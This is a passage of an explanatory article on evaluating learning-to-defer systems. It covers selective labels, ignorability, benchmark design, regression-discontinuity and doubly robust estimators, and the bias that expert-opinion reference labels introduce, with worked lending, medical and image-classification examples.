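# Selective labels and counterfactual evaluation of human–AI deferral systems

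## What past decisions record and what they leave out

A deferral system consists of a machine-learning model, a human expert, and a deferral rule that sends each case to one or the other. An online platform might let a model handle most hate-speech moderation and send a small share of posts to people. A hospital might let a model diagnose some patients and leave the others to doctors. The model or expert that receives a case decides it alone, unlike in decision support, where a human sees the model's advice before deciding. In *Predict Responsibly* (2018), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel named the training of such systems "learning to defer". They generalised rejection learning, an older idea in which a model may decline to answer at a fixed penalty, however well the next person handles the case.

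To compare one deferral system with another, researchers use its expected loss. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, write it as a sum of two parts. Let x stand for the recorded features of a case, and let g(x) be 1 if the rule defers the case to the expert and 0 if the model keeps it. Then:

expected loss = average over all cases of [ (1 − g(x)) × model's loss + g(x) × expert's loss ]

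The system's loss includes the model's mistakes only on cases the model decides and the expert's mistakes only on cases the expert decides. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer has a loss of 0, the expected loss is the share of cases the system gets wrong, and team accuracy is 1 minus that share.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right, given x. So a designer needs both error rates for each kind of case. The model's own uncertainty is not enough, as Madras and colleagues illustrate with an imagined model that detects melanoma but does badly on melanomas without pigment. Suppose it errs on 30% of those. Deferring them to a doctor prevents ten mistakes in every hundred if the doctor errs on 20% of them, but adds ten if the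 doctor errs on 40%.

Estimating the two error rates requires three facts about each past case: the answer the model would have given, the expert's decision, and the right answer, which is the hardest to get. An analyst can get the model's answer by running the model on old files. Those files include the expert's decision if humans decided every case, but once a deferral system is live, the decision is missing for cases the model keeps, because the expert never sees them. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes that an analyst can backtest a model on closed cases but cannot do the same with a loan officer.

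### Selective labels and bandit feedback

In many fields, records show the correct answer only if the decision-maker chose a particular action. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them, a lender learns whether an applicant would repay only by making the loan, and a hospital learns whether a patient would test positive only if a doctor orders the test. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) treats all three as one problem, called selective labels. A large dataset does not remove the problem. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) used data on 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, but had no outcome for any defendant whom a judge had jailed.

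Bandit feedback is closely related to selective labels. The term comes from slot machines, where a gambler learns what the chosen arm pays and nothing about the other arms. In *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) describe the typical case, the log of a website that recommends news articles. Each entry records the user's features, the list shown and the user's reaction. Such logs over-represent whatever the system that produced them favoured, and they contain no reactions to lists it did not show.

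With bandit feedback, though, every line carries some result. A doctor who chooses between two drugs later sees how the patient fared on whichever drug it was. Selective labels spread the information less evenly. If an approved borrower repays, the lender learns that approval was right and also that refusal would have been wrong, so one line settles both actions. A refused application settles neither. Bechavod and Roth (2022), in *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback*, make this the dividing line between the two settings and note an older name for the one-sided version, "apple tasting". Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, adds that the cost of a refusal is therefore unknowable from the records. (Usage is looser than these definitions. Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2021), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback*, give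 rearrest after release, a textbook selective label, as an example of bandit feedback.)

Because outcomes are recorded unevenly, an analyst can check only some of a model's disagreements with the expert. D'Amour encountered this problem as a graduate student consulting for a microlending company. Repayment data showed who was right when the model would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, but there was no repayment data when the model would have approved a loan that an officer had refused.

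### Potential outcomes, ignorability and overlap

Statisticians describe the missing entries as potential outcomes. A potential outcome is what would happen to a case under a given action, whether or not anyone took that action. A loan applicant has two, one under approval and one under refusal. The outcome under refusal is trivial, because an applicant who gets no loan cannot default on it. The outcome under approval is the one of interest, and it is defined for every applicant, including those the officer turned away. An approval is correct if the applicant would repay, and a refusal is correct if the applicant would default.

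This way of scoring assumes that the outcome depends on the decision itself, not on who made it or on the decisions in other people's cases. If borrowers are more likely to repay because they met a human officer, a loan to the same applicant can turn out differently depending on whether the officer or the model approved it, and the two can no longer be scored against a single outcome.

Palomba and colleagues apply the same vocabulary to the decision to defer. Their two actions are leaving the case to the model and sending it to the expert, and the potential outcomes are whether the model's answer would be right and whether the expert's would be. In lending, these outcomes depend on the applicant's own potential outcomes, because nobody can tell whether the officer was right to refuse a loan without knowing whether the applicant would have repaid it.

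The obvious way to estimate missing outcomes is to use similar cases whose outcomes are known. If 17% of approved applicants with a certain income and credit history defaulted, an evaluator can assume the same rate for refused applicants with that income and history. This relies on ignorability, the assumption that among cases with the same recorded features, the decision was unrelated to the potential outcomes. Gao and colleagues point out that data alone generally cannot establish whether this assumption holds; judging it also requires knowledge of how people made the decisions.

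Ignorability fails when the expert's decision relied on unrecorded information that also bears on the outcome. Balachandar and colleagues give the examples of how much pain a patient is in and how sick the patient looks. Tested and untested patients with identical files then differ in their risk. The person the decision is about can also have private knowledge. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, mention applicants who decide whether to accept the terms of a loan.

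Some unrecorded factors leave ignorability intact. A judge's bad mood, for example, changes decisions, but ignorability still holds if the mood is unrelated to what defendants do after release. Kleinberg and colleagues think much of what influences judges is of this kind. They trained an algorithm to predict whether a judge would release a given defendant, and found that releasing defendants in the order of that prediction produced better results than the judges' actual decisions. This suggests that the unrecorded factors added more noise than useful information, at least in bail decisions.

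Still, the ignorability assumption conflicts with one of the best reasons for having an expert in the system, which is that the expert may have information the model lacks. Madras and colleagues and Mozannar and Sontag both allow for such information. Gao and colleagues rule it out because it would violate ignorability, which they need in order to learn from past decisions.

Overlap, a separate condition, requires that every kind of case had some chance of receiving each action. The probability that the past decision-maker took a given action on a given kind of case is called the propensity. If a bank has refused every applicant with a recent bankruptcy, it has no approved applicants of that kind whose outcomes it could use to estimate the rest. More data of the same sort would not help, and Swaminathan and Joachims note that learning can go wrong even with unlimited records if the old policy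 never tried some options. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that selective labels make such gaps likely because the humans who chose the cases were predicting the outcome. When overlap and ignorability both hold, the records determine the missing averages exactly. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, assume both to get single-valued estimates. When they drop the restriction on how cases were selected, they get a range.

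### A worked example: one loan officer, 1,000 applications

Suppose a loan officer receives 1,000 applications that look identical in the data. An unrecorded sign, perhaps how an applicant answers a question about the business in person, separates 500 applicants with a 10% risk of default from 500 with an 80% risk. The officer reads the sign well but not perfectly.

| | Low-risk group | High-risk group | All |
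|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Approved | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Defaults among the approved | 45 | 40 | 85 (17%) |
| Refused | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Refused who would have defaulted | 5 | 360 | 365 (73%) |

The bank's records contain the 500 approvals, 85 of which ended in default, and 500 refusals with no outcome. A model trained on the approved cases finds a default rate of 17% and no feature that distinguishes one applicant from another. If it is trained to maximize accuracy, it approves everyone. De-Arteaga and colleagues explain that such a model estimates the risk for people a human has already selected, whereas the bank wants to know the risk for anyone who applies.

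An analyst now compares the model with the officer, assuming that the refused applicants resemble the approved ones and that 83% of all applicants would therefore repay. The model approves everyone, so it scores 83%. The analyst counts 415 of the officer's 500 approvals as correct, but only 85 (17%) of the 500 refusals. The officer is therefore right in 500 of 1,000 decisions, a score of 50%.

Of the 1,000, 450 would actually default. The model is right 55% of the time, while the officer is right 78% of the time, on 415 approvals and 365 refusals. The deferral rule can't distinguish between cases, so it must send them all to the officer or all to the model. Based on the analyst's figures, it sends them all to the model. Team accuracy falls from 78% to 55%, and the bank gets 450 defaults on 1,000 loans instead of the 170 it expected.

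Overlap holds here because the records show only one kind of application, and it had a 50% chance of approval. Ignorability fails, but nothing in the records would reveal this. A million applications would produce the same 83% and 50%, with narrower error bars.

The size of the mistake depends on how good the officer is. Keep the approval rate at half and vary only the officer's skill at reading the sign:

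| Officer | Defaults among the approved | Model: estimated / true accuracy | Officer: estimated / true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks at random | 45% | 55% / 55% | 50% / 50% |
| As in the example | 17% | 83% / 55% | 50% / 78% |
| Reads the sign perfectly | 10% | 90% / 55% | 50% / 85% |

By this method, any officer who approves half of a set of identical-looking applications scores 50%, regardless of what the officer knows. The model's estimated score, however, rises with the officer's skill, because a better officer's approved loans include fewer defaults, and the model is trained on those loans and credited with their outcomes. The comparison is accurate only when the officer has no unrecorded information to contribute.

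Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, studied models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs) for signs of a heart attack or the threat of one. The diagnosis requires catheterisation, an invasive test that doctors order for only some patients. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Three models trained on catheterised patients scored 0.740 to 0.770 among such patients, but 0.381 to 0.478 among untested patients, which is worse than guessing.

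Doctors send a patient with a normal-looking ECG for catheterisation mostly when something else alarms them, such as the symptoms or a blood test. Among tested patients, a normal ECG is therefore associated with disease that the ECG cannot show, and a model can learn to treat normal tracings as dangerous. By Bayes' rule, selection for testing multiplies the odds of hidden disease by a/b, where a is the chance that a patient with hidden disease is tested and b is the chance that a patient without it is tested. In the team's simulation, when testing is fully targeted, a is 81.5% and b is 13.5% at the most reassuring ECG, so the odds rise sixfold. At the most worrying ECG, both are 90% and the odds do not change.

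Part of the drop in scores could come from a change in the outcome being measured. Untested patients have no catheterisation result, so the team scored the models there on major cardiac events within 30 days, a stand-in that misses some disease and includes events with other causes. This change is unlikely to explain the whole drop, since models trained on the forms of the disease that ECGs show clearly kept an AUROC of 0.680 to 0.709.

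### When the recorded answer is an opinion

A second fault is that the recorded outcome may itself be an expert's opinion, such as a radiologist's reading of a scan, even when no outcomes are missing. The STANDING Together recommendations, published as *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, therefore ask dataset makers to document who chose the labels and how they produced them, and to flag labels that depended on individual discretion. Expert labels can also change with the choice of experts. For that reason, and because of the cost, *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) did not create them for a set of insurance claims.

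Selective labels leave visible gaps in the data, but when experts supply the labels, every row looks complete and nothing marks the wrong ones. An expert's measured "accuracy" may then amount to agreement with a colleague. Both problems can occur in one dataset. After a cardiac arrest, for example, doctors want to predict recovery, but for some patients nobody ever observes whether they would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) fills in those missing outcomes with experts' opinions.

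### Older names for the problem

Medical researchers have known the selective labels problem for decades as verification bias. Men with a high reading on the PSA blood test go on to a biopsy, which determines whether they have prostate cancer, and men with a low reading mostly do not. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 men, 100 have cancer, and the test flags 60 of them along with 90 of the 900 healthy men. Its sensitivity (the share of cancers it catches) is 60% and its specificity (the share of healthy men it clears) is 90%. If doctors biopsy everyone flagged and one in ten of the rest, the biopsied group contains 64 men with cancer, 60 of them flagged, and 171 healthy men, 81 of them cleared. Based on this group alone, the test appears to have a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 47%. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* reports that verification bias generally makes sensitivity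 look too high and specificity too low.

Begg and Greenes published a correction for verification bias in 1983. It relies on a form of ignorability, the assumption that the decision to verify depended only on recorded facts. A simulation study, *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, found that the correction fails when there are few false negatives. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, in which 26% had verification bias that the researchers had not recognised.

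Lenders call their version reject inference, which means assigning outcomes to applicants they refused. They do this because a scoring model trained only on accepted applicants performs worse when applied to all applicants, as *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) explains. One simple remedy, augmentation, reweights the accepted applicants to match the whole pool. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) notes that augmentation assumes the chance of default is unrelated to acceptance. For the 1,000 applications above, it would give 17% again.

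Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, used rejected mortgage applicants' other debts as partial evidence of how they would have repaid. Most rejected applicants have such debts, so the researchers checked for missed payments on them over the following 24 months. Rejected applicants defaulted more than approved ones, as expected if the lender has any skill. But ignorability concerns whether rejected applicants were riskier than approved applicants with the same recorded features, and the higher default rate does not by itself show that.

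Economists have studied selectively observed data since at least the work of Heckman in 1979 and Manski in 1989, which Liu and colleagues count as precursors to the current problem. *The Selective Labels Problem*, published by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues in 2017, gave the problem its present name. It used bail as its main example and proposed a method called contraction, which uses differences in leniency between decision-makers.

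Research on deferral has mostly developed separately from this. Madras and colleagues found real decisions difficult to obtain and evaluate, so they simulated experts with a second classifier that received extra information. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) still describes the basic task as learning from labelled examples. Even Gao and colleagues, who designed their system for records with missing outcomes, tested it on fully labelled datasets after hiding some of the labels.

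## Benchmarks with full labels: measuring what deferral adds

Researchers who propose a deferral method usually test it on a dataset in which every case has a reference label and an expert's answer, real or simulated. They treat the reference label as true when scoring accuracy. They train the model and the deferral rule on one part of the data and test the system on the rest. To vary coverage, the share of cases the model keeps, they move the rule's threshold, and they plot team accuracy against coverage. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) also reports accuracy separately for deferred and kept cases. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) compares methods at equal coverage, which prevents a system from outscoring others just by sending nearly every case to a good expert.

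One of Mozannar and Sontag's tests shows why both team accuracy and the share of cases deferred matter. It used CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, each labeled by about fifty online workers. For each image, they drew one worker's answer at random and treated it as the expert's. The expert was right on 95.2% of images overall, 91.0% of cats and 97.8% of horses. A simpler system, which compared the model's confidence with an estimate of the expert's, deferred 21% of the images and reached a team accuracy of 95.1%, about the same as the expert alone. A system trained by Mozannar and Sontag's method reached 96.3% but deferred 48% of the images, more than twice as many.

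### Simulated experts

Most researchers simulate experts because large public datasets with answers from several real experts are scarce, according to *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024). Mozannar and Sontag's method for simulating an expert on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes of images, became common. Their simulated expert is always right on the first k classes and guesses at random on the others. With k = 5, this expert is right on about 55% of images. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) still divides expertise by class, giving one expert the first 30% of the classes, another the next 30% and a third the remaining 40%.

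Real experts' mistakes depend on how hard a case is, and no single feature identifies the hard cases. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer* therefore makes the simulated error rate depend on many features. Madras and colleagues instead trained a second classifier to simulate the expert. *FiFAR* (2023), a fraud detection dataset, avoids this method because two similar classifiers tend to share biases, so the simulated expert may agree with the model more than a person would.

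Researchers also adjust the strength of the model and the expert until deferral is worthwhile. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, gave their ten simulated experts an accuracy of about 80% because, they explain, a system rarely defers to weak experts, and near-perfect experts make the classifier redundant. They also deliberately used a small network as the classifier, which they describe as common practice. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) used real CIFAR-10H answers but added noise to the images so that consulting people would be useful. These choices make it easier to tell a good method from a bad one. But because the researchers chose the gap between model and expert, the size of the gain is weak evidence of what a hospital could expect.

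Most simulations of experts leave out fatigue. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity on mammograms fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. They built simulated experts whose accuracy changes over a session as real CIFAR-10H workers' accuracy did. Their test is also closer to real use because, after training, only the deferred cases show the system whether the expert was right. The datasets have changed little. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), for example, tests its method on artificial data, on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts and on CIFAR-10H with real ones.

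### The effect of deferral on the deferred cases

Palomba and colleagues treated how much of a system's accuracy comes from deferral itself as a causal question. Most deferral rules give each case a reject score, which is higher when the expert seems more likely than the model to be right, and defer every case whose score reaches a threshold. For a coverage of 80%, the designer sets the threshold at the 80th percentile of the scores in a separate validation set.

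In the language of medical studies, deferral is the treatment, and the reject score is the "running variable", the number that determines which cases are treated. The outcome is 1 if the system's answer matches the reference label and 0 otherwise. T(0) is the potential outcome if the model answers, and T(1) is the potential outcome if the expert does.

The effect of deferring the case is T(1) − T(0). It is +1 if the expert corrects a mistake the model would have made, −1 if the expert makes a mistake the model would have avoided, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong.

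Developers can usually run their model easily on the deferred cases too, so they have both the model's and the expert's answer to each one. The average effect of deferring these cases is the expert's accuracy on them minus the model's. Estimating this effect doesn't require assuming ignorability, because neither answer is missing. In a drug trial, by contrast, nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

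The more usual measure is the accuracy gain, which is team accuracy minus the accuracy of the model working alone. If the system defers d of n cases, then:

team accuracy = (model's right answers on kept cases + expert's right answers on deferred cases) / n

model-alone accuracy = (model's right answers on kept cases + model's right answers on deferred cases) / n

The kept cases cancel out when we subtract, which leaves:

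accuracy gain = (d / n) × effect on the deferred cases

Suppose a system defers 100 of 1,000 cases. The expert is right on 80 of them, and the model would have been right on 60, so the effect of deferral on those cases is 20 percentage points. If the model is right on 810 of the other 900, it would score 87% alone, and the team scores 89%. The gain is only 2 points because deferral changed nothing for 90% of the cases. A system that deferred 500 cases with an effect of 4 points would also gain 2 points, but the expert would have to decide five times as many cases.

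Palomba and colleagues call the accuracy gain an inconsistent estimator of the effect, meaning that it doesn't approach the effect even with unlimited data. But they also note that dividing the gain by the share of cases deferred fixes the problem. Reporting the effect shows what the expert adds per deferred case, and researchers can compute it separately for different groups of people.

The effect of deferral compares the team only with full automation. To find out whether the team beats the expert working alone, an evaluator also needs the expert's answers on the cases the model kept, which are available in a benchmark but not in a live system.

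### Results on five datasets

Palomba and colleagues tested seven published deferral systems on one artificial dataset and four real ones: CIFAR-10H; about 25,000 tweets labelled for hate speech and offensive language; 4,400 chest X-rays labelled for cloudy areas in the lungs; and 10,000 images from Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers classify galaxies by shape. They used 70% of each dataset for training, 10% for setting thresholds and 20% for testing. On the real data, a single human annotator served as the expert.

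The table gives results for the system they selected as the most accurate on each dataset, at the coverage with the highest team accuracy. (Choosing the best coverage on the test data flatters the team slightly.)

| Dataset | Expert alone | Model alone | Team | Share kept by model | Effect on deferred cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 77.2% | 68.9% | 90.0% | 40% | +35.3 points |
| CIFAR-10H | 95.8% | 93.9% | 97.8% | 80% | +20.0 points |
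| Hate speech | 90.8% | 87.8% | 93.0% | 70% | +17.2 points |
| Chest X-rays | 87.1% | 83.2% | 90.2% | 40% | +12.3 points |
| Galaxy Zoo | 74.3% | 84.3% | 85.6% | 80% | +6.8 points |

Because the researchers ran 665 significance tests, they limited false positives by counting a result as significant only if its p-value was below 0.000075. The effects in the table easily meet this threshold on every dataset except Galaxy Zoo.

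In Galaxy Zoo the expert was much less accurate than the model, and deferral reduced accuracy whenever the model kept less than 70% of the images. The reference label was the majority vote of 30 volunteers, one of whom served as the expert, so "accuracy" here means agreement with the crowd. At 80% and 90% coverage, deferral raised accuracy by 6.8 and 9.6 points, with p-values of 0.047 and 0.036. Palomba and colleagues conclude that deferral would not improve on full automation, but the evidence neither establishes a benefit nor rules one out. The 665 tests reuse the same images many times, which makes the correction for multiple testing stricter than it needs to be. The system also deferred only about 400 test images at 80% coverage, and the results on those images are compatible with any benefit from roughly 0 to 13 points.

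The chest X-ray results are only weak evidence that deferral benefits men and women differently. At 80% coverage, deferral raised accuracy on the deferred images by 26.2 points for men and 14.5 points for women. Only the men's result passed the strict cut-off, and the researchers write that deferral benefits male patients but not female patients. The women's estimates were also positive, though, and the researchers did not report a test of the difference between the sexes. The published p-values imply a standard error of about 5 points for each group, so the 11.7-point difference has a standard error of about 7 points and a p-value of about 0.10.

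### When the model's answers are missing

Sometimes an evaluator can't get the model's answers on the deferred cases. Calls to the model may be expensive or expose sensitive data, or a company may refuse to give an outside auditor answers that its system never used. Similarly, a hospital that lets a model decide some patients' cases lacks the doctors' answers on those cases.

For these situations Palomba and colleagues use regression discontinuity, a method that Thistlethwaite and Campbell introduced in 1960 to study whether public recognition helps students win scholarships. Suppose the rule defers every case with a reject score of 0.60 or more. Cases that score 0.59 go to the model and cases that score 0.61 go to the expert, but they are otherwise almost the same. If the model is right on 70% of the cases just below the threshold and the expert is right on 78% of those just above it, deferral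 adds 8 points there. In practice, the analyst fits a line to the results on each side, gives more weight to cases near the threshold, and measures the gap between the two lines where they meet it:

local effect = (accuracy just above the threshold) − (accuracy just below it) = average of T(1) − T(0) for cases at the threshold

This requires assuming continuity, meaning that neither the model's average accuracy nor the expert's jumps at the threshold as the reject score rises. Otherwise the gap would partly reflect a difference between the cases on either side. The assumption can fail if people know how the score works and push their own cases over the threshold, or if experts try harder on cases they know the system deferred. Data cannot confirm the assumption, because nobody observes the model's accuracy above the threshold or the expert's below it.

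Data can sometimes cast doubt on the assumption, though. Palomba and colleagues looked for bunching of scores around the threshold and for effects at fake thresholds where nothing happens. The hate speech data passed both checks, but Galaxy Zoo failed both because most of its reject scores are close to a single value, so a tiny change in score can bring a large change in accuracy. A third check replaced the real outcomes with coin flips and found no effect on any dataset. This check is less informative because coin flips would show no jump even if the assumption were false.

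An operator can use the local effect to decide which way to move the threshold. Raising the threshold slightly gives the borderline cases to the model instead of the expert. That lowers team accuracy if the local effect is positive and raises it if the effect is negative, so the effect should be about zero at the best threshold. On the artificial data, the most accurate system's local effect was −35.6 points at 20% coverage and +48.5 points at 60%. As expected, it changed sign between 40% and 50% coverage, where team accuracy was highest.

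On the real datasets, the method detected few effects. Only 13 of about 240 local estimates passed the strict cut-off, and ten of those came from Galaxy Zoo, where the continuity checks failed. One reason is that the true local effects are probably small, since team accuracy often changes little as the threshold moves. Another is that the method relies on cases near the threshold, and the test sets were already small. The X-ray test set, for example, had only about 880 images. At 80% coverage, the effect on all deferred X-rays was 20.9 points and highly significant, while the local estimate was 7.7 points with a p-value of 0.33. An auditor who cannot see the model's answers on deferred cases loses much of the evidence.

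A local effect also does not measure the effect on cases far from the threshold. If an operator has used different thresholds for different batches of cases, an analyst can estimate effects for the scores in between, with further assumptions about how similar the batches are. Even then, the jump at a threshold does not capture every consequence of having one. *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* (2026) points out that a threshold can change people's incentives whether or not they end up being treated. For example, loan applicants on both sides of a threshold might change what they put in their files, and comparing the two sides would miss this.

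### Scoring a classifier on the cases it declined

*Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) offers a way to estimate a classifier's accuracy on all cases when it has declined to answer some. A hospital might want this estimate when comparing two companies' X-ray readers that leave difficult images to a radiologist, because it may sometimes have to rely on the software for those images too. The paper defines the counterfactual score as the average score a classifier would get if it had to answer every case. For a deferral system, this is the model's score if the system never deferred.

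The estimate depends on ignorability and overlap, as in lending, but ignorability is easier to meet here. A classifier can decline a case based only on its inputs, not on the right answer, so ignorability holds as long as the test cases were not in the training data. Overlap is harder to meet. A classifier could be arbitrarily bad on any kind of case that it always declines, so Choe and colleagues require enough randomness to give every case at least a small chance of getting an answer.

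In one of their examples, a classifier receives 100 images. It answers the 50 easy ones and gets them all right. It also answers 10 of the 50 hard ones, chosen at random, and gets 8 right. Its accuracy on the images it answered is 58 out of 60, or 97%. But each hard image it answered represents five hard images, so the 8 right answers count as 40. The estimated accuracy on all 100 images is therefore (50 + 40)/100, or 90%.

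With real classifiers, the evaluator has to estimate the chance of an answer for each kind of case. Choe and colleagues combine this with a prediction of the classifier's score:

estimated score = average over all cases of [ m(x) + (a / p(x)) × (s − m(x)) ]

Here m(x) is the predicted score on a case with features x, p(x) is the estimated chance that the classifier answers it, a is 1 if it answered and 0 if it declined, and s is the actual score. The formula starts with a predicted score for every case and corrects these predictions using the answered cases. Statisticians call it doubly robust because an accurate estimate of either m or p can make up for errors in the other.

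The method still fails if the estimates of m and p are both poor. In a simulation with 2,000 cases, the researchers repeatedly estimated the difference in accuracy between two classifiers and calculated 95% confidence intervals, which should miss the true value 5% of the time. The intervals missed it 5% of the time with flexible machine-learning estimates of m and p, but in essentially every run with simple linear estimates, which could not capture how the classifiers chose cases to decline.

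Palomba and colleagues object that randomness is impractical and unethical in a deferral system, because nobody sends cases to an expert at random. Choe and colleagues suggest that auditors could require companies to supply a classifier with an agreed minimum chance of answering. This answers part of the objection, because a company can show an auditor the model's answer without anyone acting on it, so chance doesn't affect how patients are treated. But a very small minimum would make the estimates noisy. If the classifier answers one difficult case in a hundred, each answer has to represent a hundred cases.

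A newer method introduces randomness only after the decisions have been made. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, study workflows in which a person and an AI system handle each case together, so nobody knows how either would have done alone. The evaluator picks some of the finished cases at random, with known probabilities, and has the person or the AI system redo them alone. The same kind of formula then estimates how each would have done alone on all the cases.

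Khosravi and Huo argue that a workflow combining people and AI is worth keeping only if it beats both the people alone and the AI alone. They reanalysed 8,723 readings of chest X-rays and possible melanomas from six clinical settings where researchers already had results for clinicians alone, the AI alone and clinicians with AI help. In all six, clinicians with AI help did better than clinicians without it but worse than the AI alone. A deferral system needs to pass the same two comparisons, and giving an expert some of the cases the model handled would supply the missing comparison with the expert alone.

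All of these methods recover missing answers from a model or an expert, but scoring those answers requires the correct label for each case. Suppose the 100 deferred cases in the earlier example were loan applications and the officer refused 40 of them. The bank could have the officer's decision and the model's answer for all 100, but it would know who repaid for at most 60. It couldn't calculate T(0) or T(1) for the other 40, and replaying those cases would only produce more answers it couldn't score. The benchmarks avoid this problem by including a label for every case, so their results depend on how accurate those labels are.

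## When the true label is another expert's opinion

In many benchmarks, the reference label is another person's reading of the same case. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* reviews 44 studies of AI systems for detecting inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 33 of them, the labels came from experts who read the same X-rays the AI received. Only six used an independent check suited to detection, such as a 3D scan or a tissue sample. Scores in those 33 studies measure how often the AI agrees with the experts, which may be higher or lower than how often it is right.

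Some fields have better reference labels than expert opinion. In breast cancer screening, researchers can use biopsies and later diagnoses instead, but they still have to decide how long to wait for a cancer to appear. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* tests follow-up periods from 12 to 48 months to find one that favours neither radiologists nor AI.

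### From accuracy to agreement

Suppose two people answer the same yes-or-no question about each case. The rater is right with probability a, and the person who supplies the reference label is right with probability r. If their mistakes are independent, both are right in a × r of cases and both are wrong in (1 − a)(1 − r). With only two possible answers, two wrong answers match, so:

agreement = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)

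A doctor who is right 90% of the time, scored against labels that are right 80% of the time, gets 0.72 + 0.02 = 74%. A doctor who never made a mistake would get 80%. An analyst who knows r can undo the damage by solving for a:

a = (agreement − (1 − r)) / (2r − 1)

Independent mistakes in the labels also shrink the measured difference in accuracy between any two raters, multiplying it by 2r − 1, where r is the accuracy of the labels. With labels that are 80% accurate, an expert who is 10 points better than the model appears to be only 6 points better. The ranking stays the same, so a rule that picks the more accurate of the two still picks correctly. But deferral usually has a cost. If that cost is equivalent to 8 extra errors per hundred cases, the expert's true lead of 10 points justifies deferral, but the measured lead of 6 makes it appear unjustified.

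A majority vote of several raters gives a better label, but it inflates a rater's score if that rater has one of the votes. If three independent raters are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right when all three are right (0.7³ = 34.3%) or exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%), for a total of 78.4%. A panel member disagrees with the majority only when both of the others take the opposite side, which happens when the member alone is right (0.7 × 0.3² = 6.3%) or alone is wrong (0.3 × 0.7² = 14.7%). The member therefore agrees with the majority 79% of the time, while an equally accurate outsider agrees with it 61% of the time (0.7 × 0.784 + 0.3 × 0.216).

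In a deferral benchmark, the expert may well be on the labeling panel while the model is not. A model as accurate as the expert then scores 18 points lower. A perfect model would score 78.4%, slightly below an expert on the panel who is wrong 30% of the time. Larger panels narrow the gap. With five such raters, a panel member scores 75% and an equally accurate outsider scores 63%.

The bias can favour the AI instead. A commentary, *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, criticises a study of cat and dog X-rays that defined the correct answer as the majority opinion of the radiologists and the AI system being tested. There were fewer than six radiologists per case on average, so the AI's vote could determine whether its own answer counted as correct.

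### Shared mistakes

The agreement formula fails if the rater and the label tend to be wrong about the same cases. This is likely for a model trained on labels from the same source, because it learns the mistakes along with everything else. Let c be the amount by which the share of cases where both are right exceeds a × r. The share where both are wrong then exceeds (1 − a)(1 − r) by the same amount, and:

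agreement = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r) + 2c

Suppose the labels are right 80% of the time and the model reproduces the label in 95% of cases, whether or not the label is right. The model then scores 95% against the labels but is correct on only 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 77% of cases. A doctor who is right on 90% of cases, with mistakes independent of the label errors, scores 74%. The model therefore ranks above the doctor even though the doctor is more accurate, and a deferral rule trained on these labels would send the doctor few cases. More labels from the same source would make the scores more precise but would not correct the ranking.

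The distortion is reversed when the label is the expert's own past decision. The expert then always matches the label, so even a doctor who decided by flipping a coin would score 100%. No model can do better, so the system learns to defer every case to the expert.

A system can also defer nearly every case because its experts really are better than its classifier. In *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts*, Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) train a system to classify images that have several experts' labels but no known right answer. In place of the truth, they use a consensus label computed from the experts' answers and the classifier's own predictions. They add a penalty that makes the classifier keep a minimum share of cases, because otherwise the system would defer almost all of them. They explain this by saying that experts generally outperform the classifier.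 That may be true, but part of the experts' measured lead comes from using their answers to compute the labels.

### How far results move in practice

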